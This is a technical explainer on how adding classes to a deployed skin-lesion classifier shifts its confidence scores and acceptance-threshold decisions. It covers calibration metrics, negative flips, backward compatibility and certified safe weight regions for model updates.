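# Preserving calibrated confidence when a deployed classifier learns new classes

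## How a deployed classifier's confidence is used, and what adding a class does to it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class on a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, and they give each prediction a confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the predicted class. In safety-critical work, an operator can let the system act on predictions above a set confidence and have a person decide the rest. Before deployment, the operator checks the confidence scores against cases with known answers. Updating the model later to add a class can also change its confidence in predictions about the old classes. An update constraint is any rule that limits how an update may change the model's weights, its outputs or the predictions it serves.

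A skin-lesion classifier might act when its confidence is above 90% and refer every other lesion to a dermatologist. Serra and Buettner (2025) use a similar example in *DATS*, in which a hospital network first learns common lesions, such as ordinary moles, and later learns rarer ones, such as vascular lesions and dermatofibroma (a benign fibrous lump). The network must refer hard cases to a doctor.

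The example is simplified, but hospitals already use a similar system. DERM, which the National Health Service (NHS) in England uses for urgent skin cancer referrals, gives each lesion one of seven possible diagnoses. According to *The technologies*, from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, a benign label leads to discharge from the urgent pathway. The algorithm does not update itself, so a new class would mean a new version. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at one hospital department, where a person reviewed every proposed discharge. These reviews led to the diagnosis of four cancers that DERM had labelled benign. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues also note that such software may report melanoma when its probability is only 5%, because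 a missed melanoma is so much worse than a needless appointment. The 90% rule leaves out this adjustment.

Referral is attractive because errors cluster among the uncertain cases. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulated referral with a model that was right on 92.4% of all cases. Referring the most uncertain 10% raised accuracy on the remainder to 95.1%, and referring 20% raised it to 98.2%. For every hundred lesions, referring 20 cut the model's errors from between seven and eight to between one and two. Some designs add a second criterion, such as entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) accepts a prediction only if its entropy also meets a set criterion.

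### Logits, confidence and calibration

A network first gives each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest of these probabilities, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities add up to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if at least one other's falls.

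The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. Calibration gives meaning to the acceptance threshold, the confidence above which the system acts without further review. If the model is calibrated and the threshold is 90%, at least 90% of the accepted predictions are right. Because this is an average over all accepted predictions, the model can still be overconfident about melanomas and underconfident about moles.

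The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test predictions into $B$ groups of similar confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence inside each group, and weights each gap by the group's size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 1,000 test lesions fall into three groups. The first has 500 predictions, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%. The second has 300, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%. The third has 200, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 percentage points.

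Only the first group is above the acceptance threshold, and the model is wrong on 7% of the cases in it. A second model could be perfectly calibrated in the two lower groups but right on only 85% of its 500 most confident predictions. Its ECE would also be 5 points, but it would be wrong on 15% of the cases that no doctor reviews. ECE alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a threshold is safe.

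### A new class enters the softmax

Class-incremental learning means training one classifier in stages, each adding classes, so that it must choose among all classes seen so far. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, distinguish this from an easier setting in which the model is told at test time which stage an input belongs to and chooses only among that stage's classes. A photograph of a lesion doesn't come with that information. The old classes (those the deployed model already knew) and the new classes (those the update adds) share one softmax, which is enough by itself to change the model's confidence.

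Suppose the deployed model knows moles, melanomas and benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths), and gives a photograph of a mole the logits 4, 1 and 0. Its confidence is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{58.3} = 0.936,$$

and the system acts. An update then adds dermatofibroma. For simplicity, assume that the three old logits stay exactly where they were and that the new class receives a logit of 2. The confidence becomes

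$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^0 + e^2} = \frac{54.6}{65.7} = 0.831.$$

The classifier still correctly predicts "mole", but the case now goes to the dermatologist. Whether this is a fault depends on whether lesions that look like this one are sometimes dermatofibromas.

The general relation is short. If $p$ is the old confidence, $z_{\text{top}}$ the logit of the predicted class and $z_{\text{new}}$ that of the added class, then as long as the prediction stands the new confidence $p'$ satisfies

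$$\frac{1}{p'} = \frac{1}{p} + e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{new}})}.$$

If the old logits stay fixed, adding a class can only lower the confidence of a prediction whose label stays the same. In the example, any new logit above about 0.85 lowers the confidence in the mole prediction below the threshold, although the label does not change until the new logit passes 4. Several new classes can together lower the confidence below the threshold even when one alone would not. Three new classes with a logit of 0 each, no higher than that of the least likely old class, lower it to 0.890.

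| Logit of the new class | Prediction for the mole | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before the update) | mole | 0.936 | system acts, correctly |
| 0 | mole | 0.920 | system acts, correctly |
| 2 | mole | 0.831 | doctor decides |
| 4.5 | dermatofibroma | 0.607 | doctor decides |
| 7 | dermatofibroma | 0.950 | system acts, wrongly |

### Confident mistakes

The last row shows the opposite failure, which is more dangerous. The referral rule works at a logit of 4.5, where the model is wrong but unsure. It no longer helps above a logit of roughly 6.3.

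There is a simple way for a picture of a mole to produce a logit that high. *CIFNet* (2025) presents a method that leaves the weights behind the old classes unchanged. The output units for the new classes learn only from new-class data, with no examples on which their output should be low, so they may respond strongly to old-class images. The network's confidence on those images can therefore change even though the old weights are frozen.

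Ordinary training changes the old part as well. When a network trains on new classes alone, its accuracy on the old ones collapses, which is called catastrophic forgetting, but its confidence need not fall too. In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, Li, Piccoli and colleagues taught a network the ten MNIST handwritten digits two at a time, without any method to prevent forgetting. Its final accuracy was 19.86%, about what it would score by getting only the last two digits right, and its ECE was 70.31%. If the model was overconfident throughout, as so large an ECE suggests, its average confidence was close to 90%. A network that learned all ten digits together reached an accuracy of 93.00%, with an ECE of 4.53%.

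The first of those networks fails so obviously that no one would deploy it, so milder cases are more instructive. In *MT-CC*, Yun, Choi and Han (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding ten classes at a time and keeping 2,000 old images for rehearsal. Averaged over the stages, accuracy was 56.47% and ECE was 27.59%. They sorted the final model's test predictions by the gap between the two largest logits. Confidence exceeded accuracy by more as the gap widened, which did not happen in a network trained on all the classes at once. A wide gap also produces high confidence, so confidence was most inflated in the predictions most likely to clear an acceptance threshold.

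Confidence also generally exceeded accuracy by more on the older classes than on the newest, although Serra and Buettner found on two datasets that the newest classes receive clearly higher confidence. The older classes therefore lose some confidence, but they lose more accuracy. Calibration error also depends a good deal on the network. Yun and colleagues measured an ECE of 6.23% on the same photographs with ViT-B/16, a much larger model, at an accuracy of 90.99%.

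### What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which class the classifier ranks first. It does not change in the mole example, and it would not change even if the same thing happened to every mole in the hospital and the automated share of the work fell to zero.

Accuracy does register wrong answers, but only their net number. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a finer count. A negative flip is an example that the old model classified correctly and the updated model gets wrong. With $\hat{y}_i$ for a model's prediction on example $i$ and $y_i$ for the true class, the negative flip rate over $N$ test examples is

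$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Their starting observation involved no new classes at all. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points, both reached an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other produces negative flips on 5.2% of images while the headline figure stands still.

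Adding classes makes the problem worse. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain this through the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit among the other classes. In the mole example, the margin shrinks from 3 to 2. Margins tend to narrow as classes are added, so a smaller shift of the boundary is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. When they added classes to a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, without any countermeasure, its error on the old classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, a net increase of under 3 points. The negative flip rate was 9.15%, but corrections on other images from the old classes offset about two-thirds of those flips.

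The negative flip rate ignores confidence. It counts a flip to a wrong answer at 55% the same as one at 99%, though a doctor sees only the first, and it doesn't count the mole that drops to 0.831. Before the update, the operator relied on the cases that the system got right and acted on. The protected set therefore consists of held-out old-class examples that the deployed model classified correctly with confidence above the acceptance threshold. Measuring the updated model on this set can show both flips to wrong answers and losses of confidence in correct ones.

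A confidence threshold chosen for one model and one population of cases may no longer work if either changes. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, fixed a threshold on images similar to those their lesion classifier had trained on. The classifier kept 35.07% of those cases and was right on 98.08% of them. On smartphone photographs from another collection, the same model and threshold kept 7.43% of cases and were right on 85.69% of them. The system therefore referred a much larger share of cases to doctors and was wrong more often on those it kept. The cause was a change of camera and case mix, not an added class, so the results show that a fixed threshold can become unreliable but don't estimate the effect of adding a class. Adding classes changes the model and often the range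 of cases it has to handle.

### What the updater has to work with

The person updating a classifier often cannot retrain it on all the data and check everything again. Zhou and colleagues explain that the old training data may be gone because of storage limits or privacy rules, and that the standard definition of class-incremental learning allows access only to the current stage's data. Many methods relax this restriction by keeping an exemplar memory, a small store of old-class training examples, for later updates. If the store has a fixed size, each class's share shrinks as classes are added. A store of 2,000 images holds 200 per class for ten classes and 20 per class for a hundred.

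A new class may have few examples from the start. Studies of few-shot updates use as few as five examples per class, and in the skin-lesion case the new classes are added late because they are rare. Having so few examples makes it hard to check the model as well as to train it. If a model accepts 20 test lesions of a new class and gets all 20 right, its true accuracy on such lesions could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% level of certainty. Ruling out an accuracy below 90% takes 29 correct answers in a row.

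Rechecking the old classes also uses up data that training needs. *T-CIL* (Hwang, Kim and Whang, 2025) reports that average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 56.25% when the whole exemplar memory (the stored examples of old classes) was used for training to 53.56% when a quarter of it was held back for checking confidence. The same examples can't be used for both purposes, because after training the model is right on nearly all of them, which makes its confidence look more justified than it is.

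Labels are also hard to get in medicine. From three months of referrals, Earnshaw and colleagues got a usable tissue diagnosis for only 353 of 1,230 lesions. A dermatologist's opinion is quicker to get, but in the main comparison it matched the exact tissue diagnosis only 61.6% of the time. Doctors also biopsy the lesions that look suspicious, so confirmed diagnoses are scarcest for the lesions on which an automated system would act alone. Of the 311 lesions for which DERM suggested a diagnosis and a dermatologist then reviewed the images, 231 led to discharge at that point and only 35 to a biopsy.

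## What an update should keep fixed: the label, the score or the calibration

With so few labelled examples to check against, whoever updates a classifier has to choose which part of its old behaviour to protect. They can try to keep the label, so that the new model puts each photograph in the same class as the old model did. They can try to keep the score, so that a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 still has that confidence after the update. Or they can try to keep the calibration, so that 95% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.95 are still right. An update can achieve any two of these aims and miss the remaining one.

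### Two aims met and one missed

Suppose the deployed model classifies 100 lesions with a confidence of 0.95 each and gets 95 right. After an update, it still gives every lesion 0.95 and gets 95 right, but it misclassifies a different five. The scores and calibration are unchanged, but ten labels have changed. Five of those changes are negative flips, where a correct label became wrong. No doctor will see them, because the system acts on all 100 cases.

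The deployed model also classifies 100 harder lesions with a confidence of 0.75 and gets 75 of them right. A different update changes no labels but gives all 200 lesions a confidence of 0.85. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, since 170 of the 200 predictions are right. But no prediction reaches a threshold of 0.9 any more, so every case goes to the dermatologist.

Calibration can fail even when the model, its labels and its scores stay the same. If dermatofibromas begin to appear among the lesions that the model scores at 0.95, it misclassifies all of them because it has no dermatofibroma class, and its accuracy at that score falls below 95%.

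ECE can hide changes in the scores of individual inputs. Vengertsev and Sherman (2024), in *Confidence Preservation Property in Knowledge Distillation Abstractions*, compared the language model BERT with smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model to reproduce another model's outputs. They took the difference between the two models' confidence on each input and averaged the squares:

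$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\text{conf}^{\text{new}}_i - \text{conf}^{\text{old}}_i\bigr)^2}$$

On a paraphrase-detection task, the two models had similar ECEs, 2.4 and 2.0, but $\sigma$ exceeded Vengertsev and Sherman's limit of 0.05. Three of their six tasks failed at first, and retuning the training fixed all three without reducing accuracy. The measure ignores inputs on which the models choose different classes, so changed labels should be counted separately. These tests also involved compressing a model, which adds no classes. When an update adds a class, some scores should change.

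### When an old score ought to fall

Let $c$ be a confidence at which the deployed model is well calibrated, and let $v$ be the share of inputs with that confidence that now belong to a new class. Among the other inputs, a share of $1-v$, the model is still right with frequency $c$. It is never right on the new-class inputs. The correct confidence in the old label is therefore

$$c' = (1-v)\cdot c + v\cdot 0 = c(1-v).$$

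Suppose a score of $c = 0.95$ is calibrated on the old classes, but a fraction $v = 0.10$ of the inputs that receive it belong to new classes. The probability that the predicted label is correct is then $c(1 - v) = 0.855$. An update that keeps the score at 0.95 leaves it 9.5 percentage points too high.

This derivation is this reference's own. It assumes that the old-class inputs have not themselves changed, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, call the class shift condition. They describe the inputs that a classifier now meets as a mixture,

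$$P_{\text{now}} = \theta\, P_{\text{old}} + (1-\theta)\, P_{\text{new}},$$

where $\theta$ is the share that comes from old classes. Later work on unseen classes, such as *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025), makes the same assumption.

The score should fall as soon as new-class inputs appear, but the system's action need not change at once. With an acceptance threshold $t$, the system should keep acting as long as $v$ is at most $1 - t/c$. The old label remains the most probable until $v$ reaches $c/(1+c)$. For a single new class, a score of 0.95 and a threshold of 90%, these limits are about 5.3% and 48.7%.

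| Share of new-class inputs among those scored 0.95 | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| up to 5.3% | system acts on the old label |
| 5.3% to 48.7% | old label stays, doctor decides |
| 48.7% to 90% | new label, doctor decides |
| 90% or more | system acts on the new label |

The share $v$ can vary with the score. Suppose that dermatofibromas make up 20 of every 1,000 lesions, and that ten of those 20 are among the 100 lesions that the model scores at 0.95. Then $v$ is 10% in that group, although the new class is only 2% of all lesions. In other score groups $v$ may be close to zero, and the old scores there should stay as they are.

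In principle, an updater can estimate $v$ without new labels. If a fraction $a$ of old-class inputs receives the score $c$, and a fraction $b$ of all current inputs receives it, the mixture formula gives $v = 1 - \theta a/b$. In the example, $a$ is 9.2% and $b$ is 10%. With only 1,000 lesions, about 100 would receive the score $c$, but chance can easily move that count up or down by ten, which puts the estimate of $v$ anywhere from zero to 0.18. With 100,000 lesions, the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point, provided that $\theta$ and $a$ are accurate. Zhang and colleagues also estimate $\theta$ from unlabelled data, which adds some error.

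They also allow for changes in how common each old class is. Suppose that 95% of the lesions scored 0.95 for mole are moles and the other 5% are melanomas. If melanomas become twice as common relative to moles, the correct confidence falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 0.905, before any new class arrives. If a new class then makes up 10% of the group, the correct confidence falls to 0.814.

*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a product similar to $c(1-v)$ for class-incremental learning. It multiplies the probability that the input belongs to a given batch of classes by the probability of the class within that batch. For an old class, these factors correspond to $1-v$ and $c$. Kim and colleagues proved that a model needs both factors to be good, and that the batch probability can be good only if the model is also good at detecting inputs from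 outside each batch. An update that preserves $c$ perfectly therefore also needs a good estimate of $1-v$. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) starts from the same product, but warns that building a separate model for each batch and relying only on standard detection methods leaves the batches isolated from one another.

### A limit on the new logits

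If the old logits stay fixed, the softmax does this multiplication automatically. If $S$ is the sum of the old exponentials and $N$ is the sum of the new ones, the confidence changes from $e^{z_{\text{top}}}/S$ to $e^{z_{\text{top}}}/(S+N)$, which is the old confidence times $S/(S+N)$. The updated model's estimate of $v$ is then $N/(S+N)$.

In the running example, a new logit of 2 gives the mole an estimated 11.2% probability of being a dermatofibroma. The fall in confidence from 0.936 to 0.831 is therefore correct if about one in nine lesions like this one is a dermatofibroma. If hardly any are, the new logit is too high.

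An updater can turn this into a constraint on each example. The prediction stays at or above the threshold $t$ as long as

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new}} e^{z_j} \;\le\; \frac{e^{z_{\text{top}}}}{t} - \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}} e^{z_k}.$$

This limit is also this reference's own derivation. For the mole and a threshold of 0.9, the right-hand side is 60.67 − 58.32 = 2.35, and its logarithm gives the earlier limit of about 0.85 on a single new logit. Three new classes with equal logits must share this allowance of 2.35, so each logit must stay below about −0.24. Classes added in later updates must fit within what remains. If a prediction is already exactly at the threshold, the allowance is zero.

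Under this limit, the new class can take at most 3.9% of the probability for this mole, which is again $1 - t/c$. But if 10% of the lesions that look like a given lesion are dermatofibromas, the limit would force the model to understate that chance. The limit should therefore apply only to inputs that give no evidence of a new class.

It also depends on the old logits staying fixed. If they move, the updater has to recalculate both sides with the updated values, and passing on the tested examples doesn't guarantee passing on others. A safe weight region is a set of weight settings that all provably meet a stated requirement on old data. Using one would let the old logits move within limits.

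### Why people benefit from stability

Even an update that raises accuracy can do harm if people have learned when to rely on the old model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose errors fall on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting it on those patients.

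In a game that tested the idea, online workers decided whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, which took longer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and working out the answer earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for instance on blue squares.

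Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. The teams then did better than they would have with the old AI if the update introduced no new errors, and worse if it did. The experiment supports preserving correct answers where people rely on them. It doesn't show that a stable score is valuable in itself, because the workers saw no confidence scores.

An acceptance threshold sets a fixed rule for when users rely on the model. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it stays right on every input where the user trusted the old model and that model was right. If "trusted" means "above the acceptance threshold", this means no negative flips on the protected set. Two hospitals with different thresholds would have different protected sets. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) similarly adjusts for individual users, because the best compromise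 between accuracy and compatibility varies between users.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measure compatibility with two scores. Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made:

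$$\text{BTC} = \frac{\#(\text{old right and new right})}{\#(\text{old right})}, \qquad \text{BEC} = \frac{\#(\text{old wrong and new wrong})}{\#(\text{new wrong})}$$

In the earlier example, the update corrected five mistakes but misclassified five other lesions. BTC is therefore 90/95, or 94.7%, and BEC is zero because every error is new.

Srivastava and colleagues found that compatibility was lost even when they trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, changing only the random seed. BTC averaged 94.5% and BEC 78.3%. The affected predictions tended to have low confidence, but some had high confidence, and a system that acts above a confidence threshold would act on those.

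An update that makes a model more accurate can still harm other software that depends on it. In one experiment, retraining a character recogniser on a larger dataset with some wrong labels raised its accuracy from 64% to 77%. But the estimated chance that it would misread "Nlke", a fake company name that a fraud filter was looking for, rose from 55% to 86.4%.

Both scores assume that the list of classes stays the same. BTC remains valid when a class is added, because the old model was never right on a new-class example. But BEC becomes inflated, because every mistake the new model makes on a new-class example counts as one the old model also made. An updater should therefore calculate BEC on old-class examples only.

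People may not adjust to a changed model. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people repeatedly used an AI and learned each time whether it had been right. In 67.3% of trials, participants did not change their reported belief about its future accuracy. Some may have rounded their answers or left small changes unreported, so this doesn't prove that they learned nothing.

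Showing people how an updated system differs from the old one can help them judge it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that moved around a simple grid, then judged whether the updated agent was better. They tended to assume that it was, but judged more accurately after seeing the old and new versions side by side in a setting where their performance differed most. A dermatologist could use such a comparison for referred cases, but nobody is there to adjust when the system acts alone.

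### Confident mistakes and the protected set

Keeping predictions fixed preserves the wrong ones as well as the right ones. A calibrated model that acts on 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence without a doctor's review is wrong on about 50 of them. Freezing all 1,000 would make those mistakes permanent. As Yan and colleagues point out, an exact copy of the old model has no negative flips but also corrects none of its mistakes. Their positive-congruent training tries to copy the old model only where it is right. Bansal and colleagues warn that training a new model to imitate the old one's probabilities pushes it towards the old mistakes.

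Knowing where the old model is right takes labels. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, ask when to replace a stored prediction if no true label is available. They combine the predictions of successive models into a probability for each class. Under one of their rules, a new label replaces the stored one only if

$$\frac{p(\text{new label is right})}{p(\text{stored label is right})} > \frac{\text{cost of a negative flip}}{\text{benefit of a correction}}.$$

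If a negative flip does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, and only two labels are possible, the stored label stays until the other is about 91% likely. This entrenches the stored label so strongly that "mole" would stand even at a 90% chance of melanoma. The weighting here depends on whether a change introduces or corrects an error, but in medicine the harm also depends on which disease the system misses.

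Srivastava and colleagues accept that a developer may give up compatibility on rare, low-stakes cases. They add that a change in the task can make an old test set obsolete. Adding a class is such a change. A lesion labeled a mole before "dermatofibroma" was an option may need a new label, so the developer has to recheck the held-out labels against the new list of classes.

After that check, the protected set contains only the deployed model's confident right answers on old classes. It excludes the model's confident mistakes, so an update can correct them. The updater should not hold every member of the set above the threshold, though, because a real mole can look so much like a dermatofibroma that the model can't give one a high score without giving it to the other. The constraint should cover only members for which the estimated $v$ is at most $1 - t/c$. The rest can stay in the set so that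 the hospital can measure how many cases will move to its doctors.

A simple first check is to run the deployed model on the examples of the new class before any update. If it accepts any of them as moles, the update has to lower its confidence on lesions of that kind. The check is weak with only 20 examples, because the model could accept none of them and still accept up to 14% of the class.

For the members that the constraint covers, the model usually only needs to keep the right label and a score above the threshold. A drop in score from 0.99 to 0.95 does not change what the system does. If the hospital also uses scores to decide which patients to see first, it needs a tighter limit on individual changes, such as a maximum for $\sigma$.

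The protected set cannot measure calibration, because the deployed model is right on every example in it. An update that raised every confidence to 0.999 and changed no labels would pass any test on this set, but it would make the system act on its own in every hard case it used to send to a doctor. To catch this, the updater needs a second held-out sample that has old and new classes in realistic proportions and includes the cases the deployed model got wrong.

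## Proofs that an update stays within safe limits

A test on the protected set finds a fault only after training has produced it. An updater can also set limits before training starts, by working out how far the weights can move without breaking a requirement on the old data. The method has four steps:

1. State a requirement, such as a confidence of at least 0.9 in the right label on old examples.
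2. Find a safe weight region around the deployed model's weights, so that every setting in it provably meets the requirement.
3. Train on the new data.
4. Whenever a training step takes the weights outside the region, move them back to the nearest point inside it. This move is a projection.

The proof covers every point in the region, so it holds for any new data, even mislabelled data. Soft weight penalties only discourage large changes, and a strong enough training signal can override them.

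### A box around two weights

Take a classifier with two classes, two input features and no hidden layers. The second class always has a logit of 0, and the first has the logit $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. For the input (2, 1) and the weights (1.5, 0.5), the score difference between the classes is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, and the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.5}} = 0.971.$$

Suppose an update may move each weight by up to $r$ in either direction. The permitted weights then form a square centred on the deployed ones. In the worst case both weights fall by $r$, which lowers the score difference by $2r + r = 3r$, so the difference must lie between $3.5 - 3r$ and $3.5 + 3r$. A confidence of 0.9 needs a difference of at least $\ln 9 = 2.197$. The whole square is therefore safe if

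$$3.5 - 3r \ge 2.197, \quad\text{or}\quad r \le 0.434.$$

With $r = 0.43$, the lowest permitted weights are (1.07, 0.07), and they give a confidence of 0.901.

Suppose training on new data would change the weights to (0.8, 0.3), lowering the confidence to 0.870. Projection raises the first weight to 1.07 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives a confidence of 0.920.

The square also excludes harmless updates. The weights (0.9, 1.2) give a confidence of 0.953, but both weights lie outside their permitted ranges, so projection changes them to (1.07, 0.93). If the new task needed the original pair, the model loses some of what it learned without becoming any safer.

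### InterContiNet

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, extended this idea to networks with several layers. Their method, InterContiNet, gives every weight a centre and a radius, so the allowed weights form a box with one dimension per weight. Interval arithmetic then computes limits on each layer's outputs from the lowest and highest values of its inputs and weights, which gives a lowest and a highest possible logit for every class. The worst case for an example combines the lowest logit of its true class with the highest logits of all the others. If the true class's logit is still the largest, every network in the box classifies that example correctly.

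At each new stage, InterContiNet first trains the centres inside the old box with an ordinary loss. It then sets the radii as wide as the old box permits and shrinks them until a chosen share of the examples passes the worst-case check. Each new box lies inside the previous one, so earlier guarantees continue to hold. In one run, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task and the setting guaranteed 95% of that, so accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5%. Actual accuracy can be far higher than the guaranteed minimum. With a setting of only 5%, first-task accuracy stayed above 90% throughout training.

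The network learned the ten classes two at a time, and it learned much less than it would have from all the data at once. The table gives its average accuracy over all ten classes.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training in stages | 19.01% | 15.56% |
| distillation from the previous model | 49.37% | 13.89% |
| InterContiNet | 40.73% | 19.07% |
| all classes at once | 98.49% | 82.72% |

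The method also can't use batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using running averages, because nobody can predict how those averages will change. Wołczyk and colleagues compute the guarantee on training examples, so it may not hold for new patients.

### The largest safe region

InterContiNet looks for a box that works. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, ask for the largest one, and they allow requirements other than accuracy. Let $\theta$ be the deployed weights, and let $\phi$ be a measure of bad behaviour on one example, so that lower values are better. An update procedure $M$ takes the weights and a new dataset $D'$ and returns a change to the weights. The procedure is $\delta$-safe if

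$$\text{for every } D', \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\, x,\, y)\bigr] \le \delta,$$

where the average runs over the old data's distribution. In their experiments $\phi$ is one minus accuracy, so $\delta = 0.1$ would mean an accuracy of at least 90% on the old task.

The definition covers the case where $D'$ is empty, so the deployed model must already meet the requirement. If it does, a procedure that never changes the weights is always safe. The definition can't require any level of performance on the new task, because $D'$ might contain only noise. A safety proof is therefore of little use without a separate measurement of what the model learned.

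Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a safe weight region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set $T$ of weight settings that contains $\theta$ and meets the requirement everywhere. The deployed weights alone form such a set, which again means doing nothing, so they look for the largest:

$$\max_T |T| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta', x, y)\bigr] \le \delta \ \text{ for all } \theta' \in T.$$

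In the two-weight example, a box centred on the deployed weights can have one-eighth more area than the square and still meet the same requirement. This box lets the first weight move by 0.32 and the second by 0.65, because the first weight has twice the effect on the score.

No practical method can search over regions of every shape, so the paper restricts the search to simple families such as boxes and zonotopes. A zonotope is a shape built by adding line segments in chosen directions, so unlike a box, it can slant. In the example, raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 2 leaves the score at 3.5, and a slanted region could extend far in that direction. The algorithm the paper describes in detail uses boxes.

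To find a large box, the algorithm balances size against the requirement in a single formula,

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\Bigl(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar\phi\bigl(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ holds the sides of the box and $\bar\phi$ is the worst case that interval arithmetic gives for each example. The search adjusts $\alpha$ to raise $L$ and adjusts $\lambda \ge 0$ to lower it. If the box breaks the requirement, the bracket is negative, so $\lambda$ grows until shrinking the box pays. This is a primal-dual search. It can stop at a box that narrowly fails, so the algorithm checks the final box separately.

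A box's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task came early. Later growth went mostly to weights with little effect on the output. The algorithm therefore saves boxes during the search and certifies each one. When training on the new task, it can project the weights onto the saved box that gives the lowest loss.

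After several updates, the weights must lie in the intersection of all the earlier regions, which can only shrink and may become empty. If the updater keeps some old data in a replay buffer, the algorithm can instead compute a new region around the current weights that meets all the old requirements.

A look-ahead buffer is a small sample from the next task. The algorithm uses it to find which weights the new task needs, then freezes many of the others so that the needed weights can move further. In the two-weight example, freezing the first weight lets the second move by 1.30 instead of 0.43. A hospital that plans to add dermatofibroma and already has a few images of it could use them as the buffer. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same kind of box to control policies in small grid worlds.

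### Why loose bounds leave little room

Interval arithmetic is exact in the two-weight example, but in deeper networks it overestimates how far the outputs can move, because it treats values that rise and fall together as independent. Suppose a hidden unit's value $h$ lies between 1 and 3, and two classes have logits $2h$ and $h$. The first logit is always larger by at least 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the logits separately, between 2 and 6 and between 1 and 3, so its lower bound on their difference is −1. The proof fails even though no setting in the box causes a mistake. The updater then has to shrink the box until the proof succeeds, which leaves fewer settings available for learning the new task.

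The error grows from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that ranges on early weights contribute most to it, so in a deep network the search may leave the early layers almost unchanged and allow substantial changes only near the output. That is a serious restriction if the new class needs visual features that the old classes did not.

One remedy is to track the differences between scores directly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the softmax inside attention layers and gets tighter limits than it would by using a separate range for each score. Its proofs cover changes to a network's input, but the same error arises when the weights change.

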